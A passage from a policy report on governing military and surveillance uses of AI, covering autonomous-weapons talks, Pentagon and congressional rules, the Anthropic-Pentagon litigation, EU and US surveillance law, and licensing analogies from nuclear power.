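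Løvold's account relies partly on what delegates said about closed meetings, so the exact share of blame is uncertain. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Either country can veto any binding rules in the next round of CCW talks.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without its opponents, as governments did for landmines. In 1996, CCW members agreed to only modest limits on mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa 14 months later. The 98 states counted in Geneva would be enough to start similar talks.

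### The Pentagon's own approval system

The United States already has something like a licence for autonomous weapons. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. The officials check that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that realistic tests have shown the weapon works, and that it complies with the laws of war.

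These two decisions resemble the ones in Belfield's proposed licence for frontier models, where a regulator would approve the training run and later the release, but here the Defense Department both applies for permission and grants it. The deputy secretary can waive the special review, though not the ordinary legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Some weapons don't need the special review, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks while a person supervises.

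Congress has required yearly reports on approvals and deployments through 2029, which lets some outsiders check how the department uses its power. But the directive is a policy, so the executive branch can change it without a vote. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to rewrite it, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

### What Congress might add

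Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Liang reports that the draft would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and define human judgement more precisely. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The department would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

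The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, not to keep such weapons out of service. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the bill would also permit a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons worked against enemies who adapted to them, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The testing requirement would be worth much less if the cut left few people to do the tests.

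The draft would outright ban using AI or an autonomous system to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This goes further than the policy in the defence act for 2025, which keeps final authorisation with humans but allows AI in early warning and communications, according to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The committee left out a separate ban, proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, on using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons.

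A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is probably the easiest military limit for rivals to accept, because leaders have little to gain by handing that decision to a machine. President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of it, but the agreement gave neither country a way to inspect the other's systems.

The House committee's draft leaves more to the Pentagon. It tells the department to update its directive and would require guidelines for AI that influences decisions about force, including software that finds targets or recommends attacks (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). The guidelines would help with the problem of the 20-second check, which rules for autonomous weapons alone would miss, but how much they helped would depend on what they required.

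Several senators introduced their own bills. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Another bill before the U.S. Congress would count a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further instructions, even when an operator watches it. Under that definition, a manufacturer could not avoid the rules by having someone monitor the weapon.

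Negotiators from the two chambers published a compromise defence bill on 8 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) calls for standards for networked autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. These provisions concern how well the systems work, not whether the armed forces should have them. The Senate committee's safeguards will become law only if they are in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

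### Anthropic's two limits

The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still barred the department from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

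On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Officials had raised the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry, as a way to compel the company (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). Anthropic refused on 26 February.

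Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet be used safely in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to the judge's summary in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or to use autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". The two sides disagreed less about whether the government should do these things than about who could rule them out.

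The government went beyond cancelling a contract. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might, for example, let an enemy spy on or sabotage military systems. He also forbade defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

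According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant risk, and three days later officials ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic pointed out that the department contradicted itself by wanting the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

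### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures and then, on 27 August, ruled them illegal. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's evidence for the measures as "slim". *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (ABC News, 2026) reports Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them, and had no real basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

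Her order does not force the Pentagon to buy anything. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the department may reject Anthropic's terms and choose another supplier, but may not use other powers to punish the company for offering those terms.

The case in Washington concerned a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for considering the continued use of Claude a security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed about how the law defines a supply-chain risk.

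| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Government-wide ban, contractor ban and one risk designation | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law |
| First ruling | March: suspended the measures | 8 April: left the exclusion in place |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon |
| Next step | The government was expected to fight the ruling | Anthropic has asked all the court's judges to rehear the case |

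Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he did not give the notice and chance to reply that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

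Despite the litigation, the Pentagon was preparing by September to move all its classified AI work from Anthropic's Claude to other suppliers by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### Can a contract do the work of a law?

Anthropic's limits stopped the Pentagon from using its model for two purposes, but they could not stop the Pentagon from pursuing those purposes. OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. It said that its agreement also reflected principles about surveillance and human responsibility for force, and that existing law and policy contained those principles. A contract that relies on existing policy protects less if that policy is weakened, and Trump has since ordered a new version of the directive on autonomous weapons.

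A supplier could do more to limit military use if all its competitors insisted on the same terms. The Pentagon has several suppliers to choose from, and *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes its close relationships with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. The Pentagon could also download an open-weight model and run it without anyone's permission.

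Anthropic says the designation that followed its refusal cost it billions of dollars in lost business. A company of Anthropic's size could survive such a designation, but a small drone-software firm with one military customer probably could not.

Critics of Anthropic fairly ask who should set these limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, and they cannot easily find out what a company has agreed to in a classified contract. This secrecy is also a reason not to rely on companies that make fewer demands.

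A statute would settle much of the dispute. If Congress banned fully autonomous weapons, a contract for "any lawful use" would exclude them, whichever company signed it. No federal law currently bans them. Anthropic's refusal may have made such a law more likely, since Liang links the wave of Senate bills to unease about the administration's changes to Pentagon policy.

### Would other countries obey?

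Opponents of a ban on military AI say that it would restrain only the countries willing to obey it. The record of chemical weapons partly supports them, since the Chemical Weapons Convention made the weapons much rarer but did not end their use. More than 190 countries belong to the treaty, and by July 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria joined in 2013, and investigators from the UN and the treaty's own inspectorate found its government responsible for a 2017 sarin attack.

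Chemical weapons were relatively easy to give up, because modern armies can protect their troops from gas and usually have better ways to attack. Autonomous weapons may be harder to give up. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so a drone that can finish its attack alone has an advantage.

Landmines are a closer comparison. The United States, Russia and China never joined the Ottawa treaty, but its members have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then led its neighbours Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to leave the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. A ban on autonomous weapons might also fail where war is most likely, even if countries that feel safe keep to it.

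### Can inspectors check software?

U.S. government lawyers argued in court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would hardware. If the Pentagon cannot evaluate a model with the supplier's help, foreign inspectors would struggle even more. An army could also show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval, then remove that requirement with a software update.

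Supporters can reply that the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem. Chlorine can purify water or kill people, so the treaty forbids toxic chemicals according to their purpose instead of banning them outright. Inspectors visit factories to check the owners' declarations. But chemicals have to be made or acquired, and they leave traces, while a government can copy software without using up any material that inspectors could count.

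The Ottawa treaty relies much less on inspection. Members report the mines they hold and destroy, while campaigners and doctors document the victims. The treaty's definition of a mine also fits autonomous weapons surprisingly well. It covers mines that explode when a person comes near or touches them, but not similar devices that a soldier sets off by hand. Adding a tripwire to a permitted device can make it a banned one.

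Investigators would have more trouble proving what happened with autonomous weapons, because a drone strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. The records that the Senate committee's draft requires would help American investigators, but an enemy government would be unlikely to hand over its own records.

### Defence at machine speed

A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 15 km away in 50 seconds. If several arrive at once, a crew may not have time to approve each shot. This is a strong objection to AI Now's rule and to any treaty that requires a separate human decision for every target.

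This objection is weaker against the two-part treaty. The ICRC's proposal would let a supervised system shoot down missiles, and the Pentagon's directive already treats such defences more leniently than other autonomous weapons. The Ottawa treaty made a similar distinction by banning anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

The harder case is an attack by hundreds of drones, in which both sides gain from reacting faster. A commander might want autonomous weapons to pursue both the drones and the people launching them. The ICRC's proposal would forbid using the weapons against those people, even if that were the quickest way to stop the attack, so governments that accepted it would give up a real military advantage.

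## Can AI mass surveillance be banned?

US law prohibits only some mass surveillance of Americans, although the Pentagon told Anthropic that it was already illegal. Police need a warrant to demand someone's location history from a technology company, but federal agencies can still buy similar records from commercial brokers. The European Union has gone further and banned several surveillance uses of AI, but the bans have exceptions for the police and do not apply to national security.

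### From one suspect to everyone

In targeted surveillance, police have a reason to suspect someone, so they follow that person or read their messages. Mass surveillance means searching the records of a large group of people, most of whom nobody suspects, to find the few who might be of interest. Some methods combine the two. If police ask for the location of every phone near a robbery, they are investigating one crime, but most of the phones belong to people who had nothing to do with it.

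The high cost of surveillance used to protect most people from it. Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated in 2014 that following someone by car cost the police about $275 an hour, while a GPS tracker left on the car for four weeks cost 36 cents an hour. Cheap tracking produces far more records than officers can study, and AI can now do much of that work.

An agency that wants to know who attends a particular mosque could buy location data from a broker and pick out the phones that are there on Fridays. The data usually identify a phone by an advertising number, but software can find where the phone is each night and look up who lives there. Face recognition can match street camera footage with passport photographs to identify people who left their phones at home. A language model can then read each person's posts, and any messages the agency holds, and summarise their opinions and friendships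 in a single file.

Reading messages used to be the slowest step in surveillance. If a million people each send 100 messages a day and an analyst needs ten seconds for each message, an agency would need about 35,000 analysts working eight-hour days. Roodman and Bye found that having an AI model answer a hard science question cost 0.04 cents. At that price per message, using a model to do the analysts' work would cost $40,000 a day, or four cents per person monitored.

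### What the EU has banned

The AI Act's bans on these practices have applied since February 2025.

| Practice | What the Act bans | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification | Police identifying people at a distance in public places | Three exceptions, with permission; searches of recorded footage |
| Face scraping | Building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | Collecting images of a particular person |
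| Social scoring | Penalising people for unrelated behaviour, or out of proportion to what they did | Scores for a related purpose, such as credit checks |
| Predictive policing | Predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality alone | Predictions about places; help with judgements based on facts linked to a crime |

The ban on predictive policing is much narrower than the one AI Now Institute wants, which has no exceptions.

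The ban on live identification covers faces, voices and ways of walking. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it applies only if the system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a place open to the public and for law enforcement. Police cannot avoid the ban by adding a short delay. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police installing mobile face-recognition cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people. A shop that used the same cameras to catch thieves on its own behalf would have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk AI.

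The European Parliament supported a complete ban in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*, but the final law has three exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, or to look for a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

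Police can use an exception only if their country has passed a law permitting it. They must assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start before getting approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. Two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The search must be for a specific person, except when there is a terrorist threat.

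These rules do not apply to an intelligence service that uses AI purely for national security, because the Act excludes such systems. The service could therefore scan a crowd that the police could not, unless national law forbade it.

Lawmakers amended the EU AI Act in July 2026 but did not suspend any existing ban, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. They added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both new bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

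Another amendment, more important for surveillance, delays the duties for searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk but does not ban. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these duties will begin in December 2027 instead of August 2026, giving police 16 more months to comply.

Enforcement has been limited. The Future of Privacy Forum found that, before the AI Act, cases about biometric identification had all been against private companies, mainly Clearview AI, an American firm that collected billions of faces from the internet and sold searches to police. Italy fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, both under privacy law. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable because it had no business in the EU. The AI Act allows larger fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but they would be just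 as hard to collect from a company with no European assets. Each country also decides whether to fine its own public authorities, so a police force might break the ban without being fined.

### What American law protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search someone's private records. But in the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for records they share with a company, such as a bank. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it fully today, police could read almost anything on a phone company's or email provider's servers without a warrant.

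The US Supreme Court rejected that result for phone locations in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to reveal which phones had been within 150 metres of a credit union. Google's records showed each phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could show which floor of a building it was on. The court ruled, by six votes to three, that obtaining two hours of these records was a search. It reasoned that people do not truly share their movements with Google just by using a phone.

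The court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. The ruling will probably not help Okello Chatrie, who pleaded guilty to the robbery, because courts can admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a defective warrant. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also notes that Google has since moved location histories onto users' devices, so it no longer has the records to hand over. Many other apps still collect location histories.

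Agencies can also avoid seeking a judge's approval by buying data. Engadget's *Don’t be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* lists the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service and the tax authority among the buyers. Tokson's *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024) reports that most government bodies that had considered the question had concluded that buying data was a valid way around the Fourth Amendment.

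In *Surveillance for Sale*, Resch reports that Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compares agencies buying location data to police paying a landlord $100 for a key instead of getting a warrant. The comparison is imperfect because brokers sell location data to many customers, while a landlord may not sell keys to anyone. But *Chatrie* strengthens the comparison, because the court held that phone users keep a privacy interest in records a company holds. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue that the court's reasoning should extend to purchases. They still expect courts to take years, partly because agencies buy data in secret and the people it covers rarely find out.

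Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies use it on hundreds of thousands of people a year, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). They also collect messages from Americans who write to those people, and can search for an American's messages without a warrant. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute quoted by Malay Mail (2026), says they do this "routinely".

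Congress let Section 702 of FISA lapse on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues because a court had approved another year of it in March. Such approvals outlast the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). This one expires on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

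### What new federal laws would add

Congress has two main choices on Section 702. H.R. 8035 would restore it unchanged, while S. 3893 would require a warrant to search the collected messages for an American. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that in November Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach a renewal to the yearly defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports the programme and also wants to renew it quickly, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". The House rejected a warrant requirement in 2024 on a 212–212 tie, so even a small change in membership could matter.

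According to *End-Running Warrants*, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would bar agencies from obtaining location data, the contents of messages and other sensitive records "in exchange for anything of value". The House passed a version in April 2024, but the Senate did not. A third proposal, first introduced in 2020, would stop federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress expressly allowed it.

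### A protest under both systems

Suppose 20,000 people march through a city and someone sets fire to a police car. The police want to identify everyone who was nearby.

| Police method | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition | Banned unless an exception applies | No federal ban; some cities and states forbid or restrict it |
| Face recognition on recordings | Only if strictly necessary and national law permits it; AI Act duties from December 2027 | No federal ban; some cities and states forbid or restrict it |
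| Demanding phone locations from a company | Generally needs a serious crime and approval from a court or independent body | Normally needs a warrant |
| Buying phone locations | Data-protection law restricts both the sale and the use | No clear federal ban |

In the EU, the police could not scan the march live. Arson is not on the Act's list of crimes, and even for a listed crime they could look only for a particular suspect, not identify everyone in the crowd. They would have a better chance of being allowed to search recordings. From December 2027 the Act will forbid searches of footage that have no link to a crime, but the burning car would provide a link. A court would then have to decide how many of the 20,000 people the arson justified identifying.

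Hungary came close to testing the ban in 2025, when it outlawed Pride marches and allowed police to use face recognition to identify people who attended. Civil-rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act, partly because the system could match images quickly enough to count as live. A huge crowd marched in Budapest anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise participants, so the legal question remained open.

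American police would need a warrant to demand the phone data. The Supreme Court mentioned protest marches and political rallies when it explained the danger, but it is unclear whether any warrant could cover a whole crowd. The circle in *Chatrie* covered about seven hectares and contained 19 phones with the Google service turned on. A circle of that size could hold all 20,000 marchers, with 3.5 square metres each.

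Laperruque and Ringrose set out three rules that courts might adopt for geofence warrants. The strictest would require evidence that everyone in the area covered probably committed the crime, which would rule out nearly all such warrants. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested a looser rule, which would require only that each person was probably a suspect or a witness. After a fire, for example, that could include most of the people who saw it. Under the third rule, courts would judge each warrant separately.

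If the judge refused, a federal agency could still try to buy the data or compare photographs of the march with a face database. *Chatrie* did not settle whether the Fourth Amendment restricts face recognition on a public street. The court's observation that phones, unlike street cameras, follow people into private homes could help the police.

### Ban the technique, require a warrant, or stop the sale?

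A ban on a particular surveillance technique is the easiest rule for the public to check, because people can see cameras and cities publish their contracts. But it covers only the technique it names, so police who are banned from matching faces can look for phones or number plates instead.

A warrant lets police use a powerful tool when they have good reason, and leaves a record that a defence lawyer can challenge. Warrants work best when police need information from a company that can refuse. Google objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants on constitutional grounds, according to Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants*. A warrant requirement does little if an agency can buy the same information, or if judges approve very broad requests.

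The third design restricts the supply of data. In 2025 Montana became the first state to stop its police from buying sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. This addresses what AI has changed most, which is how easily large collections of records can be linked. But a ban on buying data does not affect records that governments already hold. In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with each other, and the Privacy Act of 1974 only loosely restricts such sharing.

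Germany has a stricter rule on combining police data. In 2023 its Constitutional Court struck down state laws that let police use software (supplied in one state by the American company Palantir) to analyse combined databases, because the laws did not limit closely enough when police could do so. The court allowed such software if legislators specified which data police could combine and how serious a threat had to be to justify it.

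These designs work better together. In the protest example, a warrant rule would stop the demand to a phone company but not the purchase, a ban on purchases would not stop the cameras, and a ban on face recognition would do nothing about the phones.

### Have city bans held?

San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen other American cities followed. The AI Now Institute recommends similar local bans on biometric technology, citing errors that have led to wrongful arrests. Most of the evidence on compliance with the bans comes from journalists, not official audits.

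In 2024 the Washington Post found that police in San Francisco and Austin, which had both banned police use of face recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police had done so at least five times since the ban and got no matches. Austin's had received results at least 13 times. These figures include only recorded requests. New York's police, who had no ban, used face recognition in about 22,000 cases over three years. New York has about ten times San Francisco's population, but that explains only a small part of the difference, so the bans probably reduced use a great deal.

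New Orleans banned face recognition in 2020, then allowed it in 2022 for investigating particular violent crimes. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a private network of more than 200 cameras had been scanning the streets and sending officers live alerts about wanted people. The police chief suspended the alerts shortly before the report appeared. The practice had continued for about two years despite the ordinance, largely because the police neither owned the cameras nor reported the alerts.

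Legislators also change their minds. Virginia banned nearly all use of face recognition by local police in 2021, then replaced the ban with rules for its use a year later. City bans do not bind federal officers, so immigration agents can scan faces with a phone app in places where local police may not.

### The security case and the replies

In *Chatrie*, the police learned little from witnesses and camera footage except that the robber had seemed to be talking on a phone, but they got a suspect's name from location data. Supporters make a similar argument for Section 702, which *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Tucker, 2026) describes as a tool seen as vital for preventing terrorist attacks and catching foreign spies. US officials say it contributed to the operation that killed al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri in 2022.

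The most detailed figures on live face recognition come from London's Metropolitan Police, which is not subject to EU law. The force reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts from scans of more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. That error rate is very low, although eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Police scanned over 3,000 faces for every arrest, and the figures do not measure how many suspects officers would have caught anyway.

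Critics mostly accept that these tools work but want a judge to approve their use. The proposed warrant rule covers searches about Americans, so it would not have applied to al-Zawahiri, a foreigner abroad. Supporters of Section 702 have a good argument against the rule in some other cases, because investigators often search for a name to find out whether a tip deserves attention, before they have enough evidence for a warrant. An exception for emergencies would help with an imminent attack but not with a routine tip.

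The record of misuse supports the critics. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that the FBI had searched Section 702 data for information about 133 people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder, and about 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI then tightened its rules. By the government's count, the FBI's searches for information about Americans fell from as many as 3.4 million in 2021 to about 5,500 in the year to November 2024. At that level, requiring a warrant for each search would mean about 15 applications a day, which judges could probably manage.

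### Would limits on compute need surveillance too?

Critics of compute limits say that governments could enforce them only by monitoring people and companies intrusively. Heim and colleagues partly agree. They warn that when more officials can see how companies use computing power, private and commercial information is more likely to leak.

Heim and colleagues propose monitoring only very large users. Cloud companies would check the identity of customers who directly bought large amounts of AI computing, which would hardly affect ordinary consumers. Officials would rely on the usage records that cloud companies already keep. The proposal would also have the law limit what regulators may ask for, allow appeals to the courts, protect whistleblowers and require public reports on the regulator's actions.

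These safeguards suit a rule that begins at 10²⁶ FLOP, because it would affect only a few companies. They suit the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues much less well, because its limit of 16 H100s would cover universities and small firms, and its ban on research into more efficient training would require officials to know what scientists were working on. Research on algorithms doesn't require a large building, so investigators looking for secret work might have to rely on informants or on scientists' messages. The critics' charge is fair here, and it would also apply to other caps if governments kept lowering them as algorithms improved.

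Rules on how people use finished models raise a different problem, because a company that checks requests for signs of a planned attack may end up with a record of what millions of people have asked. Laperruque and Ringrose note that police can seek "reverse" searches of such records, in which a company identifies everyone who typed a certain request. *Chatrie* suggests that the Fourth Amendment can protect records like these, but courts have not yet decided what would make a warrant for them valid.

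## What do nuclear power, medicines, aviation and banking show about licensing?

In most countries, a company needs official permission before it can run a nuclear reactor, sell a new medicine, fly passengers in a new type of airliner or take deposits from the public. People who want licences for frontier AI often point to these industries. Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026) that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wants AI companies to go through an approval process like the one for medicines.

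Strict rules have often followed a disaster. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze, and a year later Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Aviation is a partial exception. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), industry leaders pressed for the 1926 law that required some certification, because they thought flying would not reach its commercial potential without it. But standards rose sharply after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Nuclear power needed a licence from the start, because it grew out of a weapons programme and governments already controlled the fuel.

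### A licence to build a reactor

Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The applicant must show how the plant would behave in accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, and that the public would be adequately protected. NRC engineers and a separate committee of experts check the analysis. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes two older routes to approval, one with separate permits to build and to operate, and the other with a single licence for both. Once a plant opens, NRC inspectors work there permanently, and the agency can order it to shut down.

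American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* says the previous process produced only two working reactors in nearly 40 years. That figure fits the single-licence route, under which only Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia have been completed. Two other reactors opened in Tennessee, in 1996 and 2016, under the older route.

Vogtle's owners applied for a licence in 2008, got it in 2012 and opened the second reactor in 2024. The project cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion. The NRC's review took four of those 16 years. Much of the later delay came from unfinished designs, faulty work and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, which designed the reactors. Licensing can be a heavier burden for a small company, though. NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing to get one small reactor design approved.

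In March 2026 the NRC (2026) issued Part 53, its first new route to a reactor licence since 1989. The older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. An NRC official quoted in ANS's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* expects the agency to approve designs in 18 months or less, and application costs to fall by half or more. In a 2023 draft analysis, the NRC estimated a smaller saving of $54–68 million for one applicant, little more than a tenth of what NuScale spent. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes a companion proposal that would let applicants reuse some tests from designs the government has already authorised.

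Legislators could repeat the NRC's mistake by writing AI rules around one technology. A threshold for training compute is already poorly suited to models that gain much of their ability by reasoning for longer after training.

Nuclear power has a very good safety record. By a widely used estimate, it causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, while coal causes about 25. Delaying a reactor can therefore cause deaths as well as cost money. A 1 GW reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. If coal supplied that electricity instead, about 190 people a year would die at the estimated rate, though a modern coal plant with good filters would kill far fewer. Delaying a useful AI model could also do harm that nobody would trace back to the regulator.

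### Counting uranium and counting chips

Governments also keep track of the uranium and plutonium inside nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which works with the UN, checks operators' accounts using inspections, cameras and seals. For each plant, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the month with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg, ships 110 kg and has 508 kg at the end. Two kilograms are missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so four such months would add up to that amount. Measurement error limits how small a loss the plant can detect. A plant that handled 8 tonnes a year and measured it to within 1% could not rule out a loss of 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs.

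Like uranium, chips are scarce and countable, and in one way they are easier to track, because they are separate units that can carry serial numbers. But they wear out. If a site with 100,000 H100s scrapped 5% of them a year, the 5,000 discarded chips would be enough for 312 clusters of the size that Scher and colleagues would leave undeclared. Inspectors would need to watch the old chips being destroyed, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap.

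The comparison with nuclear material is weaker for setting a threshold of danger. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb requires, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI requires, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount. A thief can also copy a model, unlike plutonium, and the copy remains useful even if inspectors later account for every chip that trained the model.

Belfield nevertheless proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set safety standards, check that countries and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. The third task matters politically because the IAEA, which has 178 members, also has a statutory duty to promote peaceful nuclear energy, and this gives countries without nuclear weapons a reason to join. Belfield also proposes an agreement under which a country could import advanced chips only if the new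 agency had certified that country's rules.

He expects the agency to develop in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test new models, then share methods and data. Governments would then agree on standards at summits. Officials would next begin to monitor compliance, and they would try out audits and inspections of data centres only in the last phase. The IAEA also began modestly, with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

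Belfield answers three criticisms. The first is that governments disagree about the danger, and he replies that tests of new models will supply evidence. The second is that software is intangible, and he replies that training AI requires enormous buildings and a supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each product on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which he disputes.

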